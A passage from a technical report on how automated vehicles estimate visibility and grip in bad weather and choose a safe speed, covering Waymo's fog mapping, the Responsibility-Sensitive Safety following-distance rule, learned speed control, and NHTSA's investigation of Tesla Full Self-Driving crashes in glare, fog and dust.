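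Radar echoes also weakened in fog, although fog droplets barely affect radio waves. The echoes faded over several hours while visibility stayed about the same, which Smith and colleagues attribute to water collecting on the sensor and the targets. Panwar and colleagues' simulation leaves radar unchanged in fog, so it misses this effect. All three types of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain ended.

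Smith and colleagues conclude that no single weather measurement predicts how well a sensor will work, and that a vehicle must partly measure its own sensors' performance. Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system shows what can happen when such a check fails.

Snow can affect lidar more abruptly than fog. *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* (2022) defines lidar visibility as the distance at which a beam has a 50% chance of reaching an object without hitting a snowflake. This distance was about 40 m in a calm snowfall and 5 m in a gust during a heavier storm.

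Radar's weaknesses have more to do with the objects than the weather. *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a review, explains that radar's low resolution makes it hard to tell pedestrians in a crowd apart. At 100 m, a radar that can separate objects only if they are at least one degree apart will merge any within 1.7 m of each other, such as a person and a parked car.

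Radar also has difficulty with stationary objects. It directly measures how fast an object is approaching, which makes a moving car stand out from its surroundings. A stopped car approaches at the same speed as the signs, barriers and bridges around it, so the radar can distinguish it only by position. Finer resolution helps with both problems. Waymo (2020) introduced a higher-resolution "imaging" radar with its fifth-generation sensors, and said it could measure an object's velocity "or lack thereof" in rain, fog and snow.

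### The San Francisco fog map

Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) describes the first stage of the work. Some of the company's cars carried instruments that measured the density of fog droplets, to show how different fogs affected the sensors. Waymo used the data to teach its system to recognise fog and adjust its driving, and to simulate fog for testing. Its pictures of the city show a visibility of 500 m as very foggy and 1,300 m as not foggy. Even 500 m is thin fog by road-safety standards, since Germany's speed cap applies only when visibility is below 50 m.

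By November 2022, Waymo's cars could measure fog with the sensors they already used for driving. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) explains that the company combined data from its cameras, lidar and radar with reference readings from dedicated visibility instruments to develop a numerical estimate of meteorological visibility. The system also used the presence or absence of raindrops on the sensors' windows to classify the weather. Each car could then detect fog or rain in real time and determine how heavy it was.

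Waymo compared its fleet's coverage with that of existing weather services. Most weather stations are at airports, and San Francisco's airport is roughly 17 km from the Sunset district on the city's ocean side, where conditions can be very different. The station on Mount Umunhum, to the south, is at 3,553 feet (1,083 m), so it cannot observe the weather below most of the region's clouds, which lie between 1,500 and 2,500 feet. Satellites and weather radar do not directly measure conditions near the ground. Waymo says its cars detected drizzle that the local weather radar missed.

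Waymo combined the cars' measurements into a map and showed a time-lapse of it for 17 August. The company says the map let it follow fog as it came in from the Pacific and burned off later in the morning, and see where conditions were getting worse or better. It used this information to run its services in San Francisco and Phoenix, and to define the weather in which its cars may operate.

This is good evidence that a fleet can map fog in more detail than a few fixed stations can. Independently, Smith and colleagues note that visibility can differ greatly across their 250 m site while fog forms or clears. But Waymo published no error figures for its visibility estimate and no numbers for how much visibility differed between districts. It is therefore unclear how well a car could tell 100 m visibility from 50 m, where a mistake would matter most.

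A car that can measure fog can't necessarily drive through it. *Waymo Briefly Sidelines Test Vehicles Due to Fog*, an undated report in The Truth About Cars, describes dense fog holding up some of Waymo's test cars in San Francisco. Waymo had earlier said that its cars would come to a safe stop if the weather became too bad, so stopping may have been the intended response.

### What newer sensors changed

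Waymo (2024) presented a sixth generation of sensors with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, which together cover distances of up to 500 m. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, according to the trade site Electrek. Waymo says it gave each type of sensor extra range in clear air as a margin for bad weather.

Extra range in clear air gives a lidar less of an advantage in fog. In Li and colleagues' formula, the strength of a lidar echo is proportional to e^(−2βx)/x². Suppose one lidar can just detect an object from 250 m in clear air, and a more powerful one can detect it from 500 m. If we ignore false echoes from droplets, their ranges in fog are as follows.

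| Visibility | Lidar with 250 m range in clear air | Lidar with 500 m range in clear air |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 121 m | 175 m |
| 165 m | 70 m | 93 m |
| 100 m | 52 m | 67 m |
| 50 m | 34 m | 42 m |

Doubling the clear-air range requires an echo four times as strong, but adds only 8 m of range in the thickest fog. Radar therefore has more room for improvement in dense fog, provided it can identify what it detects.

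When it began driverless operations with the new system, Waymo (2026) described changes to all three types of sensor. The cameras use a 17-megapixel imager that can pick out details in shadow while headlights shine directly into it. Waymo redesigned the lidar to get through bad weather and heavy spray on motorways, and wrote new radar software for rain and snow. Waymo gives no measured ranges for any of these conditions.

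The new system also has built-in camera cleaning, which addresses the problem Smith and colleagues found with drops on the window. Fifth-generation cars already used water-repellent films, puffs of air and wipers. The fleet still shares its weather data. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* describes each car as a mobile weather station that informs its own driving and that of the other cars in the city.

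### Why visibility is not sight distance

A car's sight distance would equal the visibility of the air only if the observer had a 5 percent contrast threshold, the object were large, black and seen against the horizon, and nothing blocked the view.

An object's size matters as well as its colour. The WMO guide recommends judging visibility by objects at least half a degree wide, because smaller ones disappear at shorter distances. A person half a metre wide appears narrower than half a degree beyond 57 m. In fog with 100 m visibility, a driver may therefore see a dark lorry at nearly 100 m but a pedestrian only from much closer. A car's sight distance also depends on the object and the sensor. Its radar may detect the lorry well beyond 100 m.

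Hills and bends limit sight distance in any weather. On a bend of radius R, with a hedge at a distance m inside the car's path, the sight distance is about √(8Rm). With a radius of 400 m and a hedge 5 m away, that is 126 m, even if the visibility is 20 km. At a hilltop, a higher sensor has a longer sight distance. If the crest curves with a radius of 2,000 m, a driver whose eyes are 1.2 m above the road can see an object 0.3 m tall from about 104 m, and a lidar on the roof at 2 m can detect it from about 124 m.

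On city streets, parked cars often limit visibility. A child standing behind a parked van may come into view only when the car is a few metres away, and neither better sensors on the car nor clearer air will reveal the child sooner. To choose a safe speed, a system has to account for people who may be hidden as well as for how far it can see.

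## Turning estimates into a speed: a formal rule and learning from human drivers

A system that has estimated grip and sight distance still has to choose a speed. Engineers can write a rule that calculates a safe speed or gap, or they can train a model to drive at the speeds that people choose. The best-known rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Training on human speed choices goes back at least to Stanley, the Stanford University car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

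### The RSS following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that road testing alone cannot show that an automated car is safe enough. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving. Testing to that standard would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. They propose instead to prove that a car's decisions never cause a crash. The proof cannot rule out every crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it.

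RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind". The smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
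- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop if it is speeding up when the front car brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 97 m to stop and the front car needs 39 m, so the gap must be at least 58 m. The table shows how the gap changes with the braking values. The last column gives how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly this gap.

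| Assumption | b_min | b_max | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1,420 |
| Wet road, both values halved | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 104 m | 830 |
| Wet road, only the rear car's value halved | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 143 m | 610 |
| Dry road, front car could stop instantly | 4 m/s² | no limit | 97 m | 880 |

Under RSS, a gap shorter than d is dangerous. The rear car may then accelerate at no more than a for the time ρ, after which it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Since the gap was safe until it fell below d, and d allows for the worst case that can follow, the cars do not collide. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so it covers the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about moving systems.

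### Road users the car cannot see

RSS also applies to road users hidden by an obstruction or beyond the range of the car's sensors. The car must respond as if any hidden position might contain a road user moving at any speed, except in cases that RSS classes as unreasonable. Without these exceptions, a car could never pull out of a side road with a blocked view, because someone might be approaching very fast. Developers therefore limit the speeds the car must allow for, depending on the place and on who has priority.

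If a hidden car might be standing still, the automated car must be able to stop within its sight distance. Setting v_f to zero and d to the sight distance gives the highest safe speed. For a view of 50 m and the values above, it is 62 km/h on the dry road and 44 km/h on the wet one. Setting a to zero as well turns the RSS formula into the ordinary stopping-distance formula, with b_min in place of μg. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the same principle to hill crests, where the car plans its speed so that it can stop for a vehicle just beyond the crest.

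The exceptions make the rule more lenient than the laws that require drivers to stop within the distance they can see. A car following another may assume that the one in front has kept a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that without this assumption, a car at 30 m/s would have to stay 45 m behind even if it could brake at 10 m/s², and that motorway drivers commonly keep a much shorter distance.

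In a fog pile-up, this assumption fails. If the front car in the dry-road example hits a wreck and stops almost instantly, it does not travel the 39 m that the formula subtracted. The rear car, braking at 4 m/s², then hits it at 64 km/h. Under RSS, the rear driver would not be responsible for that crash, although a court applying Ohio's assured-clear-distance rule might well disagree.

### Which assumptions developers must consider

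Every RSS parameter is an assumption, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose its value. They regard a very large b_max as too defensive for normal traffic, because the rear car must then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. If b_max is too small, the guarantee fails when the car ahead brakes harder than assumed.

The engineering organisation IEEE has standardised part of this task in IEEE 2846, and has since approved an amendment. *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a minimum set of assumptions, with bounds, about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in the safety models of automated driving systems. A companion guide, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, covers how to choose values for a given type of scenario and road.

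IEEE 2846 covers assumptions about other road users, such as b_max and the speed of a hidden car. But b_min describes the automated car itself, and depends on its brakes, its tyres and the grip of the road. Developers can therefore follow the standard carefully and still overestimate how well their own car will stop on ice.

### When the braking values are wrong

The proof holds only if the rear car can brake at b_min, so an error in estimating grip can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the rear car mistakes a wet road for a dry one and keeps the 58 m gap, although both cars can brake only half as hard as it assumes. If the front car brakes fully, the rear car hits it at 49 km/h. Until the crash, the rear car's calculation still rates the gap as safe.

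Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined this weakness in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a paper from a joint project between a safety consultancy and Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They list many reasons why a car might brake worse than expected, including worn tyres, overheated or wet brakes, slopes and bends. Knowing the average grip over a kilometre doesn't help much, because what matters is the grip under each tyre during the stop. The front car might brake on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

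They also found that the formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose both cars in the example travel at 25 m/s, but the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero, since the rear car stops in a shorter distance. Yet the front car slows during the rear car's response time, and the cars would touch unless they started about 2 m apart. The original proof assumed that the front car could brake harder than the rear car, and Koopman and colleagues added an equation for the other case.

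One way to handle uncertain grip is to plan for the worst. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gaps this would require at 25 m/s, using a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.3g. The table gives some of their results, and each gap allows for the worst combination of values within its ranges.

| Hardest braking by the front car | Rear car can brake at 0.05–0.1g | Rear car can brake at 0.3–0.4g | Rear car can brake at 0.6–1.0g |
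|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5g | 664 m | 68 m | 9 m |
| 0.7–1.0g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| 1g or more | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

The first column of gaps corresponds to very slippery ice. A motorway lane that carries 2,000 cars an hour at 25 m/s has gaps of only 40 m between cars 5 m long. A car that always allowed for ice would stay about 700 m behind the car ahead, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the theory, acknowledges that the rules can reduce progress, comfort and fuel efficiency, and discusses less conservative versions, including one that lets a car swerve as well as brake. On a slippery road, however, swerving uses the same limited grip as braking.

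### Adapting the values to the weather

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that developers could use different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues similarly divide the operational design domain into many small "micro-ODDs". One might cover dry, flat motorways and another icy hills. Each has its own limits on braking, and the proof applies within those limits. The car needs long gaps only when it selects one that includes ice.

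The uncertainty then lies only in whether the car has selected the right part. Koopman and colleagues suggest basing that choice on probabilities. A car approaching a bridge in near-freezing weather should assume that the bridge is icy, even with no direct evidence of ice. It might normally pass parked cars at moderate speed, but slow to a crawl if a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. They also point out that separate parts are useful only if the car can tell them apart. Wet asphalt and black ice, for example, are hard to distinguish.

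In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that adapts RSS limits automatically. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and answer in words, examines an image from the front camera. It classifies the road as dry, wet or snowy, and reports the weather, time of day and street lighting. A table converts the road surface into a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, respectively. The weather, time of day and lighting determine a visibility score, o, between 0 and 1.

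The friction coefficient limits the combined braking and cornering that the system allows. It also lowers b_min to μg, where that is below the limit of the brakes. Poor visibility adds an extra following distance of

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

where d₀ and τ set the size of the margin and α is at most 1. A separate controller then steers and brakes within these limits, updating its commands 20 times a second.

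In simulation, the researchers compared this system with one that used the same rules but always assumed a dry road and a clear view. The car in front drove at a constant speed and then braked hard to a stop. On a dry road, both systems succeeded in every run. The fixed system succeeded in 94 percent of runs on a wet road on a rainy night and in 50 percent on snow, while the adaptive system succeeded in every run in both conditions. Most of the fixed system's failures on snow happened because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and left its lane.

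In snow, even without a car ahead, the fixed system stayed in its lane only at the lowest speed tested on each route, 40 km/h in town and 70 km/h on the highway. The adaptive system slowed before bends and completed every run, averaging 44 km/h. Its following distance also grew as visibility fell, from an average of 24 m on a clear day to 48 m on an unlit night.

These results show what adapting the limits can achieve when the car recognises the surface correctly. The vision-language model was trained on images from the same simulator and answered all four questions correctly for 98 percent of test images, up from 43 percent before that training. Yang and colleagues also set the three friction values to match the simulator, so the car nearly always had the right value. The model had no class for ice, and if it classed black ice on a real road as wet, it would set μ at 0.4 when the true value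 might be 0.1.

A second limit of the design is that visibility affects only the gap to a car the system has already detected. With no car detected, the controller treats the road ahead as clear and aims for its normal cruising speed, so fog alone does not slow it down. The system would still need a rule that keeps its speed low enough to stop within its sight distance.

The surrounding traffic is another source of information. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting how other vehicles will move, infers RSS braking and acceleration values from how nearby vehicles have been driving. This lets the values vary with the road and weather without a direct measurement of grip. But cruising cars reveal little about grip, and if nearby drivers slow too little on ice, a car that bases its speed on theirs will also go too fast.

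### Allowing for a chance of error

Instead of choosing a worst case, a planner can limit the probability of being wrong. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) does this for the uncertain future positions of other vehicles. Its planner must keep the probability of violating a safety constraint below a chosen value, ε. Applied to the choice of speed, a constraint of this kind would be

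P(vt + v²/(2μg) ≤ S) ≥ 1 − ε

The left side is the probability that the car can stop within its sight distance, S. Lower grip always lengthens the stopping distance, so if S is known, the car can meet the constraint by planning for a cautious value of μ that the true grip falls below with probability ε. This value is the lower limit of a prediction interval, which some camera-based methods already provide.

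Suppose a car can see 50 m ahead and reacts in 0.5 seconds. It estimates μ at 0.4, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Accepted chance of not stopping in time (ε) | μ to plan for | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 65 km/h |
| 5% | 0.24 | 51 km/h |
| 1% | 0.17 | 43 km/h |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 32 km/h |

These chances apply only if an obstacle appears at the edge of the car's view, which is rare, so the risk per kilometre is far lower. If fog also makes the sight distance uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 m, the speed for ε = 5 percent falls from 51 to about 46 km/h.

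Planners often use a quicker approximation. *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty* (2026), a paper on driving a course as fast as possible, adds a safety margin of γσ to keep the tyres within their grip. Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity the planner must limit, and γ is a multiplier set by the required probability, about 1.64 for 95 percent. The method calculates σ by treating the equations as linear near the expected values.

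That shortcut would be risky for stopping distance, which grows faster and faster as grip falls. In the example above, the shortcut would allow 55 km/h for ε = 5 percent. At that speed, the true chance of not stopping in time is about 12 percent.

Koopman and colleagues object to putting probabilities into the RSS equations because that could remove much of the benefit of a formal proof. They also reject "worst-case" limits that hold only most of the time. Their alternative still uses probabilities to select the current conditions, so the two approaches differ mainly in where they handle uncertainty. A separate decision about conditions is easier to inspect and test. A chance constraint adjusts the speed more smoothly, but a system can satisfy it in its own calculations even when its probabilities are wrong, for example if it underestimates the chance of ice.

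### Learning speed from people

Stanley, a driverless car, drove a 132-mile desert course in just under seven hours to win the 2005 Grand Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Rough ground could damage the car at high speed, and its engineers had no simple formula for how much it should slow down. Stavens, Hoffmann and Thrun tuned the trade-off between shock and speed to match human driving, as they describe in *Online Speed Adaptation using Supervised Learning for High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomous Driving*. This speed-control software determined Stanley's speed for nearly 20 percent of the race, more than anything else except DARPA's speed limits.

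Stanley learned from a human driver how to respond to rough ground, but this did not help it detect the ground in advance. The car measured shock with an inertial sensor, so it sometimes slowed down only after hitting a rough patch. Wheel-based grip estimates have the same weakness on ice.

Stavens and Thrun (2012), in *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, later used recordings from the race to train a system to predict rough patches from the car's roof-mounted lasers, using the shock measured as the car crossed each patch as the correct answer. This was hard because rough patches are often only a few centimetres high, while an error of half a degree in the car's estimated orientation could shift a laser measurement by more than 50 cm. Severe shocks were also rare, with only 42 of the 11,470 shocks in ten miles of training data meeting the researchers'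 threshold. Even so, the method significantly reduced the shock to the vehicle with only a small loss of average speed.

Many current driving systems are end-to-end models, which learn to turn sensor data directly into a path and a speed, mostly by imitating recorded human driving. If people slow down when they see spray, brake lights or a car in the ditch, the model can learn to do the same without calculating μ and without an engineer listing the cues that matter. It can also learn habits that are hard to write as rules, such as slowing before a shaded bend on a frosty morning.

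The model also learns people's mistakes. Almost all drivers who slow too little on ice still get home safely, so their recordings look like examples of good driving. A model that copied them perfectly would be no safer on ice than they are. Training only on careful drivers would help, but identifying them would require knowing how slippery the road was.

Some of the cues drivers use never reach the model. Suppose drivers feel ice through the steering and slow to 50 km/h, but drive at 80 km/h on wet roads that look identical to the camera. If 10 percent of these scenes are icy, a model trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 77 km/h for all of them, which is almost right on the wet roads but dangerously fast on the icy ones.

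*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) identifies related problems with learning from recorded driving. A recording shows one driver's behaviour in each scene, although several might be valid, and the alternatives differ mostly in speed rather than path. Recordings can also be noisy or ambiguous, which makes the training data inconsistent. The method adds a component that scores possible speeds without imitating a driver. It raised the driving scores of two well-known end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, by 28.5 and 32.7 points on a simulated benchmark. Scoring speeds by their results avoids copying human errors, but a model can learn about ice from a simulator only if the simulator reproduces ice accurately.

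Rare situations remain difficult for models that drive well in ordinary traffic. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) reports that UniAD and VAD performed notably worse when surrounding vehicles behaved dangerously. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two other models in 100 simulated scenarios and found that bad weather changed the kind of mistake each one made. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, left its lane or hit roadside objects much more often on stormy nights. LEAD, which also has radar and lidar, did not show this increase but failed in other ways.

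In one scenario, a child came into SimLingo's view 0.65 seconds before impact. The model did not brake in any sustained way and hit the child at 35.9 km/h. When the child appeared, the car was about 6.5 m away. A car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds can stop within that distance from 25 km/h on a dry road. To avoid the collision by braking, SimLingo would have had to slow down before the child appeared, as a careful driver might on a street where someone could be hidden.

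Developers can combine the two approaches by using a learned model to choose an initial speed and an RSS-style rule to reduce it when necessary. The rule would correct the model if it followed too closely or drove too fast for the distance it can see. But it would not correct an error about grip that affects both, so if both rely on a camera system that misclassifies ice as water, the rule will allow a dangerous speed.

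### Other drivers, and whether to go at all

The RSS rules provably prevent crashes if every road user follows them, but a driver who has lost control on ice cannot brake at b_min or stay in lane as they require. Koopman and colleagues describe an icy valley where the front car slides down one side, partway up the other and then back into the car behind. A careful human driver might wait at the top until the road was clear. An imitation model could learn such caution from recordings, but few recordings will include a sliding car.

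Slowing down also creates a risk from behind. Suppose an automated car has slowed to 48 km/h on hard ice (μ = 0.2) and a driver approaches from behind at 76 km/h. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver must notice the difference in speed at least 27 m away to avoid a collision. In dense fog, the driver may not see the car soon enough. A human driving the slower car might reduce speed gradually, switch on the hazard lights or leave the road at the next exit.

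RSS deliberately does not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered such a rule, but it could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front. Leaving it out lets the system check each nearby car separately, which simplifies the calculation and the proof. Under RSS, the rear driver is responsible if the two collide, but the people in the front car may still be hurt. A planner could account for the risk from behind separately, as long as it never allowed the car to go too fast to stop for what lies ahead.

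Neither approach covers the decision whether to make the trip. A stopping-distance rule gives a speed for almost any conditions, even if that speed is 10 km/h on a motorway where everyone else is driving at 70. Recordings of human driving come only from people who set out, so a model trained on them has no examples of drivers who stayed at home.

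## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Any rule for choosing a speed depends on an accurate sight distance. If a system's view shrinks from 150 m to 40 m and it does not detect the change, it keeps driving as if the road were clear. The best-documented case is Full Self-Driving (FSD), which the American carmaker Tesla sells for its electric cars. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD since 2024 over crashes in glare, fog and dust.

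Despite its name, FSD is driver assistance (SAE Level 2), though it works on city streets as well as motorways. In 2024 Tesla changed its label from "Beta" to "Supervised". When the cameras cannot see, the safeguards are the driver and the system's own detection of degraded camera performance. Neither prevented the collisions that NHTSA is investigating.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD on 17 October 2024 after four crashes, which it lists in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). In each one, a Tesla with FSD running crashed after entering an area where glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone. NHTSA learned of the crashes through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. The investigation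 covered about 2.4 million cars.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002). Its opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes and covers 3,203,754 vehicles, including cars from two further model years. Tesla reported two of the crashes, and the others came from crash reports or the media. The agency also named six more recent incidents that it planned to analyse. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes this phase within 18 months, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

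NHTSA also changed its description of the alleged defect, from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility in 2024 to a failure of degradation detection to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver in 2026. No camera can see far through thick dust, but a camera-only car could in principle do what the newer description implies it should, which is to recognise that it cannot see and tell the driver in time.

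The investigation covers reduced visibility, which NHTSA defines as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. The agency notes that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness, so the investigation does not cover all bad weather. It also does not cover road grip.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 more questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA moved the deadline for eight of the answers from 12 August to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Those eight include the timing of the alerts in each crash. No recall over this defect had been reported by early December 2026.

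### Cameras without radar

Tesla's earlier cars used cameras and radar. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. Electrek reports that Tesla's engineers had advised against dropping radar because cameras alone would be vulnerable to interference from the environment. As part of the change, Tesla developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

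Radar can extend a car's view in fog, and it can also reveal when a camera can't see. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera shows an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before working out which. A car with only cameras has to detect a camera failure from the images alone.

A driving system can easily recognise that mud is covering a lens, because the picture goes dark or stops changing. Fog and dust are harder to recognise because they hide distant objects first. In fog with 100 m visibility, the lane markings near the bumper still look sharp, so a system that checks its view by whether it can find the lane may rate that view as good. A stopped car 80 m ahead keeps only 9 percent of its contrast and may be too faint to detect.

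In its July letter, NHTSA named two versions of Tesla's detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Both appear to be trained classifiers, because NHTSA asked for the size of their training sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the threshold at which each one triggers. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it called particularly relevant to the design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document is not public, and NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

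### What NHTSA found

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In these, FSD again either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each of them, it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

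If FSD was tracking a car ahead on a motorway and the car disappeared without turning off or changing lanes, the most likely explanation was that FSD could no longer see it, and a system could treat that loss as a warning. There is no such warning when FSD never detects a vehicle.

Tesla began work on an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it filed its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, but would not have changed the other six. Tesla has the most interest in a high estimate. NHTSA's concern covers both the original and updated versions.

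The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period.

Low-visibility crashes are especially easy to miss, because a car that does not detect fog will not record it. NHTSA's first set of questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), defined the relevant crashes to include those where the vehicle had detected reduced visibility or a consumer had alleged it. The 2026 letter added conditions identified in an assessment after the crash, so a crash can count even if the car recorded nothing unusual.

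### Tesla's answers

Tesla says FSD does not replace the driver. It told NHTSA in April 2024 that it uses its manual, on-screen messages and instruction video to tell drivers that the car is not autonomous and that they must stay vigilant and in control. On this view, a driver who meets fog should take over or slow down, whether or not the car alerts them.

Tesla addresses glare with what it calls "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. A camera normally converts its sensor's raw readings into a picture that suits human eyes, which can wash out detail near a bright light. A network that works from the raw readings can keep some of that detail.

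Raw readings cannot restore information that the sensor never captured. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly by about its square root. If the edge of a vehicle differs from its background by 100 photons in 1,000, the random variation is about 32, so the edge stands out. If scattered sunlight adds 9,000 photons, the variation rises to 100 and hides the edge. Stronger glare can fill the pixel, so it gives the same reading whatever is in front of it. Photon-counting may therefore reduce the effect of glare substantially, but it is hard to believe that it "eliminates" the effect, and the claim as NHTSA reports it does not cover fog or dust.

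According to release notes reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla owners test FSD Beta 10.69.25 during the cold Christmas holidays*, Tesla had already moved its object detection to photon-count video in a 2022 version, with special emphasis on low visibility. It is unclear how that version relates to the 2025 breakthrough. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the 2025 capability or the degradation detection update, or which cars had them. In its July letter, NHTSA asks which hardware can run photon-counting and whether each car that crashed had it.

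Later versions of FSD sometimes adapt to poor conditions. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions* (2025) describes a drive in a downpour during which FSD capped its speed and displayed a message about poor road conditions. This is the right kind of response, and it doesn't depend on how quickly the driver reacts, but the evidence is a single drive by an enthusiast.

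Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) credits the April 2026 version with a 20 percent faster reaction time and better understanding of its surroundings in low visibility. If the earlier reaction time was 0.5 seconds, a 20 percent cut shortens the stopping distance by about 3 m at 70 mph (113 km/h), but it doesn't help if the system never detects the obstacle. For version 15, which reached early users in November 2026, Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* points out that Tesla did not say what it was comparing against.

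Tesla's detailed account of the crashes remains private. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked for permanent confidentiality, arguing that releasing its answers would help competitors and give hostile parties material to smear the brand. Another set of answers, from the summer of 2025, has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes mainly through the agency's short summaries.

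### How early a warning has to come

NHTSA does not specify how many seconds the drivers had when it uses the phrase "immediately before". A car at 70 mph covers 31 m every second and needs 62 m to brake to a stop on a dry road with μ = 0.8. The driver must therefore start braking at least 2.0 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at that speed, and needs additional time to respond to the alert.

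If the alert comes T seconds before impact and the driver takes t seconds to brake, the car hits the obstacle at

√(v² − 2μgv(T − t))

as long as T is greater than t. If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time. The table uses three values of t. The shortest, 1.5 seconds, suits an alert driver who is already watching the road. The longer ones are illustrations of a driver who first has to look up, find out what is wrong and decide what to do.

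| Alert comes before impact by | Driver brakes after 1.5 s | Driver brakes after 3 s | Driver brakes after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 113 km/h | 113 km/h | 113 km/h |
| 2 s | 98 km/h | 113 km/h | 113 km/h |
| 3 s | 56 km/h | 113 km/h | 113 km/h |
| 4 s | stops | 80 km/h | 113 km/h |
| 5 s | stops | stops | 113 km/h |
| 7 s | stops | stops | stops |

With one second's notice, even an attentive driver hits the obstacle at full speed. Steering can avoid a collision more quickly than braking. A car accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² moves 2 m in one second, which may be enough to miss a stopped vehicle. But the driver still has to react first, and in fog or dust may be unable to tell whether the next lane is free.

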